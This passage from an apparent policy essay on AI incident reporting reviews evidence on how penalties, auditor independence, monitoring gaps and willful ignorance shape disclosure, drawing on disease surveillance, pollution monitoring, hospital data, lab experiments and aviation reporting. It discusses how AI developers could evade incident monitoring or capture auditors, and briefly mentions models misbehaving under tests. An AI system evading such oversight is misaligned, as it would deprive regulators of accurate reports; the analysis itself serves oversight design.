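Twenty-one of the 54 countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where large epidemics are common. Reporting fell much less there than elsewhere after 1988, and the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly, so the missing reports probably concerned small outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with a long record of epidemics could not credibly claim to have none. In terms of the worked example above, its chance of exposure was already high. If AI developers behave similarly, a trigger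 will suppress reports of minor incidents at developers with good reputations before reports of major incidents at developers with bad reputations.

### Other explanations for the meningitis results

Country fixed effects can't settle what caused these changes. They remove permanent differences between countries, which could not have changed the average trend anyway because every country appears in every year. The changes could still be due to something else that happened in many countries at about the same time.

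Meningitis reporting could have fallen after 1988 simply because an epidemic had passed. Epidemics in the region recur every five to 12 years, and the outbreaks of 1987 and 1996 were nine years apart. A comparison with measles can't test this explanation, because measles doesn't follow the same cycle. But the cycle doesn't explain the later rise well, because more countries reported cases in 2002 than in 1996, which was itself an epidemic year.

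Vaccination may also have prevented some outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that it should then also have reduced reporting in the countries with the most meningitis, where reporting hardly fell. But the study records only whether a country reported any cases, which weakens this reply. Vaccination could halve the cases in a country with 2,000 and the country would still count as reporting, while vaccinating a few pilgrims could bring a country with three cases to zero.

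The WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis when the vaccine program began, which could also explain the rise in reporting. Laxminarayan and colleagues answer that they expected better procedures to matter most inside the belt, whereas the rise was larger outside it. The same limitation applies to this answer, because reporting had less room to rise in belt countries, most of which already reported some cases every year.

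Even so, reporting of meningitis began to fall and then to rise at about the times the incentives changed, while reporting of measles did not. The researchers got similar results when they used cholera as the comparison instead of measles. This is moderately good evidence that incentives mattered. The evidence is stronger for the vaccine program than for the Hajj requirement, although it is unclear how much of the later rise came from the vaccine and how much from the new reporting method. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study of this kind cannot prove causation.

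They also conclude that incentives are likely to matter more in the long term than help with surveillance. That may be right, but they did not measure help with surveillance, so they could not compare the two.

### Looking, counting and disclosing an outbreak

A country that reports no meningitis may have stopped testing for it, given it another name or kept quiet about cases. The study can't distinguish between these, and governments have done all three with other diseases. The National Research Council's *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009) argues that countries that fear sanctions are likely to spend less on surveillance. It also describes how officials in India reported cholera as gastroenteritis, and how several Caribbean countries called dengue a "viral fever" to protect tourism.

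Vietnam, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Indonesia all declared outbreaks of avian influenza between January 8 and January 25, 2004. Such close timing is very unlikely for a disease spreading naturally, so the declarations were probably delayed. In Indonesia, people had unofficially detected the disease the previous August. Poor laboratories and pressure from industries that stood to lose exports contributed to the delays.

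The Hajj requirement mainly changed how much a country stood to lose by disclosing cases. The vaccine program rewarded looking for cases as well as disclosing them, because a country had to count cases district by district to show that the weekly number had crossed the threshold. The program sped up improvements in surveillance.

The Hajj requirement was a mild penalty, similar to a light safeguard on an AI model. It cost money and caused inconvenience, but it also protected people. Most of the burden fell on pilgrims, and little fell directly on the government that decided whether to report. An AI developer would bear much more of the burden of its own safeguards. If such a mild consequence reduced reporting, heavier safeguards might reduce it more. However, a developer is one organization facing one regulator and may respond differently from a health ministry.

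The vaccine was an unusually suitable reward for reporting because it also addressed the problem being reported. A regulator could do something similar by paying for extra monitoring, or lending engineers, once a developer's incident count crossed a threshold.

The size of the help matters, however. According to the National Research Council, medical assistance is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the trade a country loses by reporting. The Council also says that governments that slaughter infected livestock generally pay farmers 75 to 90 percent of what live animals were worth before the outbreak. If they pay too little, farmers hide sick animals, and if they pay too much, people bring in animals from elsewhere to collect the money.

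### When the WHO could publish without consent

On November 27, 2002, a system that scans online media for signs of disease alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. The Chinese government dismissed the WHO's request for information. It confirmed an outbreak only after another request in February, and said the outbreak was under control. The WHO issued its first global alert about the disease, later known as SARS, on March 12, 15 weeks after the first warning. The rules at the time did not let the WHO alert its members to an outbreak without the affected country's consent.

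Revised rules that took effect in June 2007 allow the WHO to share outbreak information from sources other than the affected country if that country doesn't cooperate and the risk is large enough. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) compared outbreak reports before and after this change. Reporting rose among countries politically isolated from the United States and its allies, but the paper found no such rise among countries isolated from China or Russia.

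Ge argues that isolated countries have the most to lose from a report. Rich countries send help to the neighbors and trading partners they have close ties with, and avoid closing their borders to them. A country without such ties can expect restrictions and little help, so before 2007 it did better by staying silent. Once the WHO could publish anyway, silence no longer prevented the restrictions.

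The 2007 rules also covered more diseases and required countries to maintain surveillance, but Ge regards the power to publish as the main cause of the rise. The surveillance obligations applied to all members, so they don't readily explain a rise concentrated in isolated countries, unless those countries started with weaker surveillance and had more room to improve.

An AI developer is more like an isolated country than an average one, because it too gets little help in return for a report. The 2007 change made silence less valuable, and third-party collection would do the same for AI incidents. But Ge's argument applies only where the outside body can already detect the outbreak. An AI incident database with the power to publish would put little pressure on a developer whose incidents leave traces only in its own logs.

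### Pollution monitors that go offline on bad days

When a country stops reporting, it is unclear whether it has also stopped looking. Air pollution monitors offer a clearer test, because missing readings are recorded.

US states run the monitors that determine whether their own counties meet federal air quality standards. If a county fails, the state must write plant-by-plant rules to clean up the air, and any factory adding capacity there must use the lowest-emission technology regardless of cost. A monitor can typically miss a quarter of its required readings every three months without consequence. The Environmental Protection Agency ignores the missing days, so the recorded average is lower if a monitor is off on the dirtiest days.

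*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether air quality monitors were more likely to be off around days when local officials expected high readings. It identified those days from the public alerts that local governments issue when they forecast bad air.

The researchers first examined a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. In September 2013, aides of the state's governor closed lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge as political retribution, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. But over seven years, the monitor also collected data less often around the 21 alerts issued when officials expected bad air. It normally collected data on 88 percent of days, and that rate was almost 29 percentage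 points lower on the day of an alert and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the pattern, they assigned the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of these assignments produced a pattern as extreme as the real one.

They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged about 159 whose pattern would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce about 68, so up to four in ten of the flagged monitors may have been flagged wrongly. But the excess came from monitors that stopped running around alerts, not from monitors that became more reliable, and 60 percent of the flagged monitors were in just 14 metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, compared with about four expected by chance. Most monitors elsewhere ran steadily through the alerts.

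Monitors in counties failing the standards were about 56 percent more likely than average to be among those flagged. This is evidence that the gaps are linked to the penalty, but it is not conclusive, because dirtier counties probably issue more alerts, and a test based on more alerts can detect a smaller drop, whatever caused it.

EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local staff might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for coming pollution. The researchers replied that the monitors then missed the peak that the maintenance was supposed to prepare them for. They also tried to predict the gaps from weather data with several machine-learning methods, but none did better than always guessing that the monitor was on. Still, they had no evidence of officials' intentions, and the pattern would mislead the EPA even if nobody shut down a monitor to hide pollution.

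Readings from nearby monitors suggest that pollution exceeded the level of the annual standard on about 23 percent of the days missing from flagged monitors that measured fine particles. Mu and colleagues estimate that each flagged monitor cost its county about $67 million a year in lost health benefits, but the estimate rests on a long chain of assumptions about how often a missing day keeps a county from failing the standard and how much failing would have reduced its pollution.

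A failing grade for air quality is the penalty in these studies most like a safeguard triggered by AI incidents. It is imposed when measured harm crosses a threshold, it is expensive, and it protects the public. The main difference is that factories bear most of the cost, while a state agency runs the monitor. An AI company bears the cost and also does the monitoring, so its motive to avoid detecting harm should be stronger.

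A company can also predict when incidents are likely, because its staff know when a test will push a model to misbehave or when a new feature will reach millions of users. An inspector could compare monitoring coverage on those days with coverage on ordinary days, as Mu and colleagues did for days with alerts. This would require a record of when monitors ran, which the company could supply without sharing user data.

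Regulators could also penalize gaps in monitoring data. In the EPA's Acid Rain Program, power plants must measure their sulfur dioxide emissions continuously. If a plant captures less than 90 percent of the hourly data, the program fills each gap with the highest reading from the previous 720 hours. Turning off the monitor then costs more than leaving it on, and the program has a near-perfect compliance record. An equivalent rule for AI would assign each unmonitored day the developer's worst recent incident rate. That would work for frequent incidents, but if a developer's recent count is zero because it never looked, its gaps would be filled with zeros.

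### China's switch to automatic monitors

In China, local officials could influence air quality readings as well as their timing. They had a career incentive to do so because their superiors judged them partly on air quality. The central government reduced that influence when it automated monitoring, but it didn't change the consequences of a bad reading.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city changed its monitoring equipment. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose immediately by 35 percent and stayed higher. Changing the equipment would not change the real pollution, and cities switched on different days, so weather or a national campaign is unlikely to explain the jump. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had left out about a quarter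 of the pollution. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that residents had been underestimating the danger.

The jump mainly reflects a change in disclosure, since the old monitors were taking readings but the published numbers were too low. Some of it could also come from differences in how the new equipment measures, which a comparison around the switching date can't rule out on its own. The officials personally faced a worse chance of promotion. That penalty is more like tying an AI company manager's bonus to having few incidents than like imposing a safeguard on a model.

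Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that automated, real-time monitoring in China led officials to act against more of the firms that polluted and to choose their targets better. They also found that pollution fell. These effects were stronger where officials had little scope to manipulate the data.

Officials still manipulated readings after monitoring was automated. Some sprayed water near the sensors to lower particle readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into the equipment. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) reports that, after automation, cities with a history of manipulation had larger gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored areas. These cities seem to have responded to the automated monitors by cleaning the air around them. An AI developer could similarly fix the behaviors that an outside monitor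 checks and leave similar ones alone.

In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded its firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5 percent. Only cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted did this. After a city awarded a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite measurements of pollution did not, and officials took less action against polluters within 15 kilometers of a station. By a rough calculation, these arrangements undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them.

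The central government did not let cities pay for the monitoring because it had seen part of this danger, but it did not stop them from paying the same firms for something else. Companies that evaluate AI models could face the same temptation if they also sell consulting, data or software to the developers they evaluate. Requiring the regulator to choose and pay the evaluator would not be enough without a limit on that other business.

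### Hospitals that scan more find more clots

In each of these cases, someone could gain by looking less or reporting less. The hospital evidence instead concerns how counting detected problems affects an organization that looks hard for them.

Patients can develop blood clots in their veins after surgery. US hospitals publish how often this happens as a measure of their quality of care. Some clots cause no obvious symptoms, so the reported rate depends partly on how often doctors order scans. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined almost 955,000 discharges after 11 types of major surgery at 2,786 hospitals. The researchers divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each scanned for clots. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

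| Hospitals | Scans per 1,000 patients | Clots recorded per 1,000 patients | Clots per 100 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Quarter that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 | 8 |

After adjustment for patient risk, the hospitals that scanned most recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those that scanned least. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5 percent compared with 93.3) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate could easily choose one that was worse at finding clots.

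Causation could also run the other way, because a hospital whose patients have more clots will see more swollen legs and order more scans. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) therefore used clinical data and more detailed risk adjustment. Scanning was still the dominant influence on the recorded rate, and no other hospital characteristic had a significant association with it. This makes sicker patients a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

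The differences in scanning probably reflect medical habits rather than attempts to protect scores, because the data come from 2009 and 2010, before the clot rate affected payment. The study still shows that a count can penalize a hospital for looking for clots even if nobody is gaming it. *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care* explains that the clot measure is one component of a score that feeds into a program affecting up to 2 percent of a hospital's Medicare payments. This later penalty is much milder than withdrawing an AI model from the market, and it gives a hospital little reason to leave a patient's clot untreated.

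A limit of 10 recorded clots per 1,000 patients would therefore restrict the average hospital in the group that scanned most, but not the average hospital in the group that scanned least. Similarly, the 12-incident trigger discussed above applied to a developer only if it monitored for incidents.

Dividing by the number of scans would not solve this. The hospitals that scanned least found 16 clots per 100 scans, twice the rate at those that scanned most, presumably because they scanned only patients who already seemed likely to have one. This measure makes the hospitals that scanned most look better, but any hospital could improve its score by scanning healthy people. Similarly, a developer judged on incidents per log reviewed could improve its score by having staff read thousands of logs unlikely to contain incidents. A fairer comparison would have an outside body randomly select the same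 share of logs from every developer and examine them in the same way, so that the count did not depend on how hard each developer chose to look.

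## Controlled experiments on auditors, self-auditing and chosen ignorance

In a controlled experiment, unlike a natural one, researchers set the rules and decide at random who faces which ones, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the rules. One such experiment, on auditors who measured pollution at factories in India, came close to testing the idea that an outside body should recheck a random sample of a developer's logs.

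### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors visit three times a year to sample air and wastewater, and send their readings to the state's pollution control board. The board can bar auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

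Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers before the trial that the reports were unreliable. Some audits cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of collecting the samples and testing them in a laboratory. At that price, auditors were presumably making up some of the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. Their trial covered all 473 plants that they identified as owing an audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

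- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
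- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings, using percentages calculated from the trial's regression estimates.

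| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system: auditors | Old system: repeat readings | New system: auditors | New system: repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Water pollutants | 81% | 54% | 65% | 55% |
| Air pollutants | 90% | 59% | 70% | 73% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5 percent.

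In the old reports on airborne particles, auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, but the repeat readings placed only 19 percent in that range. The repeat readings also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted only to please clients would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. If so, the old system produced auditors who often skipped the measurement, as well as auditors who took it and lied about the result.

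Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired it. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. For AI, this suggests that an evaluator's reputation is a weaker assurance than the terms it works under.

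### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation is large here, nearly seven times the legal limit for plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, on one common measure of organic waste in water. The estimate is imprecise, and a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

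Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than a tenth of the board's responses when its own inspectors found a plant at less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 percent when they found one above ten times the limit.

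Once plants could no longer control the measurement, those facing severe penalties reduced the harm itself. This supports the hope that, under a harm-based trigger, a developer that can't keep its incident count down any other way will make its model safer. But better auditing made little difference to plants that expected only a warning letter. Similarly, an honest incident count would do little to change the behavior of a developer that was far from the trigger or doubted that anyone would enforce it.

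Plants could still avoid scrutiny under the new system by not submitting an audit. In each year of the trial, between 26 and 36 percent of plants in each group submitted none, and the new system did not significantly change that share. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that they owed an audit, while others risked a penalty. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that did not submit. Independent auditing would likewise not help if an AI developer could withhold its logs and pay a tolerable fine.

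Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters just for that day. An AI developer with the same notice could limit its most careful monitoring to the weeks an auditor planned to examine.

### Whether independence was enough

The trial cannot show the effect of independence alone. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package because they had too few plants to test each separately. The results would look the same if repeat measurements had produced most of the effect and random assignment very little.

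They also expected the parts to depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, an assigned auditor can accept a payment from the plant to report a low figure. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with some checks. An independent auditor whose fee doesn't cover laboratory tests has a reason to skip them.

The timing of the changes gives some evidence about the separate parts of the new system. Auditors under it were already reporting more pollution in the first season, a year before the bonuses began, so the bonuses weren't necessary for an improvement. When the bonuses started, reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests the bonuses improved accuracy further, although their timing was not random and something else could have changed that season.

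Repeat measurements may have helped even where the plant paid the auditor. After the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors with a recently checked client reported more accurately at their other plants under that system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Higher pay alone is less likely to explain the overall result, because audit firms that earned the higher fee at some plants kept misreporting at others.

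A rule that required AI developers to hire an outside auditor would therefore resemble the system that failed in Gujarat. Having a regulator choose and pay the auditor would reproduce two of the four parts of the reform tested in the trial. The trial supports this arrangement only when it is combined with a fee that covers the work and checks on the auditor's findings.

A second auditor could check the first one's work more easily for AI than for factory emissions, because both can read exactly the same logs if the developer keeps them, while emissions can change in the days between two visits. The results would be harder to judge, because auditors may honestly disagree about whether an agent's behavior was an incident, while laboratories can compare emissions readings with a fixed legal limit. A bonus for matching the second auditor might therefore reward the first for guessing what the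 second would say.

Random assignment also needs a supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and their tests were routine. AI evaluators with enough expertise are scarcer and may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years in such cases, but this would give the developer more time to win the auditor over. They also warn that the staff who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with auditors, which a two-year trial could easily miss. The Chinese cities got around a similar reform in a different way, by giving other contracts to their air quality monitors.

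Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital. A leading AI developer has far more money and political influence to use against an unwelcome auditor, so the trial is stronger evidence that bad incentives will corrupt AI audits than that this system will fix them.

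### Paying to learn of one's own accidents

Outside auditors can examine only part of what a developer does, so regulators also want developers to search for incidents themselves. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested whether lower penalties encourage people to look for their own violations. The participants were 180 students at the University of Massachusetts, who earned about $15 each plus a $5 attendance fee.

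Each student chose how likely an accident would be, from 5 to 95 percent, and earned less for choosing a lower risk. There was then a 60 percent chance of an audit, which would reveal any accident and bring a fine of $2.50. An accident therefore cost a student 0.6 × $2.50 = $1.50 on average.

In six variations, students could disclose an accident and pay a smaller, certain fine. In three of these, they learned for free whether an accident had occurred. In the other three, learning cost 20 cents, and students who did not pay could not disclose and faced the usual audit and fine instead. Every student played all seven versions. The table shows how many of the 180 chose to disclose, along with the number of accidents and audits expected from their choices.

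| Cost of finding out | Fine after disclosure | Chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to disclose | – | – | 92 | 108 |
| Free | $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 96 |
| Free | $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 82 |
| Free | $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 61 |
| $0.20 | $1.50 | 66 | 86 | 86 |
| $0.20 | $0.97 | 94 | 99 | 73 |
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 134 | 119 | 51 |

Charging students 20 cents for the information, much less than the fines at stake, reduced the number who chose to disclose. The number fell by about a sixth, from 79 to 66, when the fine was $1.50, and by about a fifth, from 117 to 94, when it was $0.97.

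The results support Kaplow and Shavell's argument for leniency when people already know what they have done. A guaranteed fine of $1.50, equal to the average cost of staying silent, led 79 people to disclose, with almost no change in accidents. When people had to pay to learn what they had done, the fine had to fall to $0.97 for buying that knowledge to be the cheaper choice on average. Accidents then rose from 92 to 99, a barely statistically significant difference. The worked example above has the same trade-off.

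The increase came from students who planned to disclose. When finding out cost 20 cents and the fine was $0.97, they chose an average accident risk of about 64 percent, compared with 45 percent for students who did not plan to disclose. Some of this difference may have arisen because reckless players, who had the most to gain from a small fine, were more likely to choose disclosure. But accidents also rose across the whole group each time the fine fell, which this self-selection alone would not explain.

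In one version, students disclosed more often than the theory predicted. Disclosing meant paying 20 cents to replace an expected fine of $1.50 with a certain fine of the same size, which nobody who cared only about average cost would do. Yet 66 students disclosed, and accidents did not rise. Many of them may have disliked the uncertainty, although Murphy and Stranlund did not measure attitudes to risk. An AI company might also disclose to avoid the risk of a sudden, open-ended suspension, so a smaller discount could be enough for some developers. Every student played the version without disclosure first, so practice may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

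The experiment leaves out some features of the AI problem. Students committed to disclosing before they learned whether an accident had occurred, so nobody had to decide whether to disclose a known accident. An audit brought the same fine whether or not the student had paid to find out. The experiment therefore can't show whether an extra penalty for hiding a known accident would stop people from looking, as it does in the worked example. It also leaves out the risk that an internal search creates evidence for the authorities to find. Murphy and Stranlund suggest that later experiments could test this.

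Searching was also unrealistically easy in the experiment, because a student paid 20 cents and got a certain answer. Murphy and Stranlund cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at just four of its plants and collected between 4 and 7 million observations. OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face breach covered billions of runs, and its staff still had to decide which ones counted. The experiment is good evidence of the direction in which a search cost and a discount push people, but its percentages are weak evidence of how much a developer would respond.

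### Choosing not to know

The students' accidents harmed nobody, so conscience did not affect their decisions. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied people who could avoid learning whether they were hurting someone else. A participant chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. Another person would receive $1 or $5, but the participant did not know which option was better for that person. In one version, the other person got $1 from A and $5 from B. In the other, A was better for both. Participants could click a button to find out, for free, which version they were playing.

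According to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44 percent of participants chose without clicking. Participants were also less generous than people who knew from the start that their sacrifice would help. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Someone who takes the $6 without clicking can believe that the choice may have done no harm.

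Other researchers have repeated the result many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind version. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in similar experiments and found that 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

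Grossman and Hua found that results varied widely around the average, with between 16 and 73 percent of participants staying ignorant across 14 of the studies. They also list experiments with no effect, including some in Norway. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* suggests that exceptions may occur because people have less need of an excuse when taking the largest bribe does not break a strong social norm. Similarly, employees who see nothing wrong with a model's behavior would not need to avoid learning about it.

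Some people avoid information for reasons other than protecting their conscience. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), 878 online participants made several kinds of decisions with hidden information. The share who chose not to see the information was 23 percent when they divided money between themselves and a charity, 20 percent when they divided it between two charities and had to weigh fairness against a larger total, and 13 percent when one option was simply better for the charities. In both decisions involving two charities, participants had no selfish choice to excuse.

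By comparing each person's decisions, tho Pesch and colleagues sorted the cases of ignorance in which participants' own money was at stake. About 41 percent came from people who avoided information only in that situation. Roughly half of these people also chose generously when they knew the consequences and selfishly when they could avoid knowing. This pattern is the clearest sign that ignorance served as an excuse, and it accounts for about 21 percent of the cases. A third of the cases came from people who never looked in any situation, probably because they weren't paying attention, and 19 percent from people who seemed to dislike making trade-offs.

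These figures are approximate because the researchers inferred motives from patterns of choices. The researchers also identified a flaw in the usual evidence for selfishness. Vu and colleagues had concluded that selfishness was the main cause, partly because people who stayed ignorant were more likely to take the larger payment. But while the other person's payoff is hidden, the larger payment is the only visible difference between the options, so someone who wasn't paying attention would choose it too.

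OpenAI's missed incidents raise the same problem, because a company that does not search its logs will keep running a profitable model whatever its motive for not searching. A better test would follow tho Pesch and colleagues by comparing how hard the same developer searches when a finding would be expensive and when it would not. For example, a developer might search carefully for bugs that waste computing power but rarely for misconduct that could trigger safeguards. Differences in how easily the two can be detected would complicate the comparison.

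### From individuals to a company

Participants in these games gain no money by staying ignorant, because clicking to find out is free and does not change what they can earn. Ignorance protects only their image. An AI developer may also avoid lawsuits and safeguards by not knowing, as the economic models assume. The experiments therefore suggest that protecting one's image is an additional reason not to look, and it could affect employees even if reporting an incident cost the company nothing.

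A company does not feel guilt, however, and its employees share the work of looking and deciding. A safety researcher who would always click the button may work under a manager who decides how many logs the team can read. That manager can keep the team from finding problems by approving a smaller budget, without having to avoid any particular fact. But a large developer also employs people whose job is to find problems, and they may gain status from finding a serious one. The students and online participants in these games had no such colleagues. The share of them who stayed ignorant is therefore a poor guide to the share of developers that would do the same, or to the share of incidents that would go unexamined.

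The experiments are more useful for showing what makes ignorance attractive. Grossman and Hua describe evidence that people who stay ignorant can avoid some of the blame for a harmful choice. A regulator that punishes developers only for what they knew would strengthen this advantage. This is one reason Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed lower fines for firms that had investigated.

Small changes in procedure can also affect how often people remain ignorant. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua review, ignorance was most common when participants stayed uninformed unless they acted, less common when they had to choose explicitly, and least common when they saw the information unless they declined it. An AI developer could apply this by running its monitors on every model unless a named manager recorded a decision to turn them off. The manager might still switch them off, since other experiments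 have found high rates of ignorance even when people had to choose it actively.

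## Records of programs that protect or reward those who report

Regulators have tried for decades to encourage reporting by promising protection or money to those who report. The pilots, companies and employees in these programs were not randomly assigned, so it is harder than in an experiment to tell what caused a change in reporting. But the stakes were real, because a pilot who reported could lose a license and a company could lose millions of dollars.

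### How the US aviation system handles a report

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told United, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

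The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely if the space agency, NASA, collected the reports and kept the names from the FAA. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a report. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
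2. NASA screens the report. It passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with names attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards once it has removed the identities, and publishes what it learns from the reports.
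5. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the pilot can produce the stamped strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still record the violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot meets certain conditions.

The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or accident or shown that the pilot was unqualified. The pilot must also have no violations on record from the previous five years. Because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, a pilot who receives one waiver may have to wait five years to qualify for another.

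The pilot must report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they learned of it or should have. Someone who chooses not to check therefore can't use ignorance to extend the deadline. A safe harbor for AI developers would need a similar clause. Otherwise, a developer that never read its logs could wait until an outsider exposed an incident and then claim protection for reporting it promptly.

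According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Boldmethod, an aviation training site, says the system has received more than 1.5 million reports. The reports provide a lot of information about hazards, but their number doesn't show how many people would have reported without protection. The system's effect on accidents is also unclear. In 2004 the GAO noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating the system's effectiveness (Toffel and Short, 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*).

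### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark provides a better test because its rules changed twice. In 1997 its aviation regulator had to release the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information act. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

Air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained on national television why they were reluctant to report. A parliamentary committee considered the issue, and Parliament unanimously changed the law the following year.

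The new law requires pilots, controllers, certified mechanics and certified airports to report safety problems, and those who don't can be fined. In return, nobody can use a report to prosecute or discipline the person who made it. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and leaking a reporter's identity is an offense.

SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains the limits of this immunity. The person must report within 72 hours, and the immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An employer can still retrain a controller or take one off duty for safety reasons. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too, so staying silent is risky whenever somebody else may have noticed.

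Reporting rose sharply at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

Denmark's own account, in ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), also covers the other groups. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent over the first two years. In 2002 the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about a quarter of them about air traffic control. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen.

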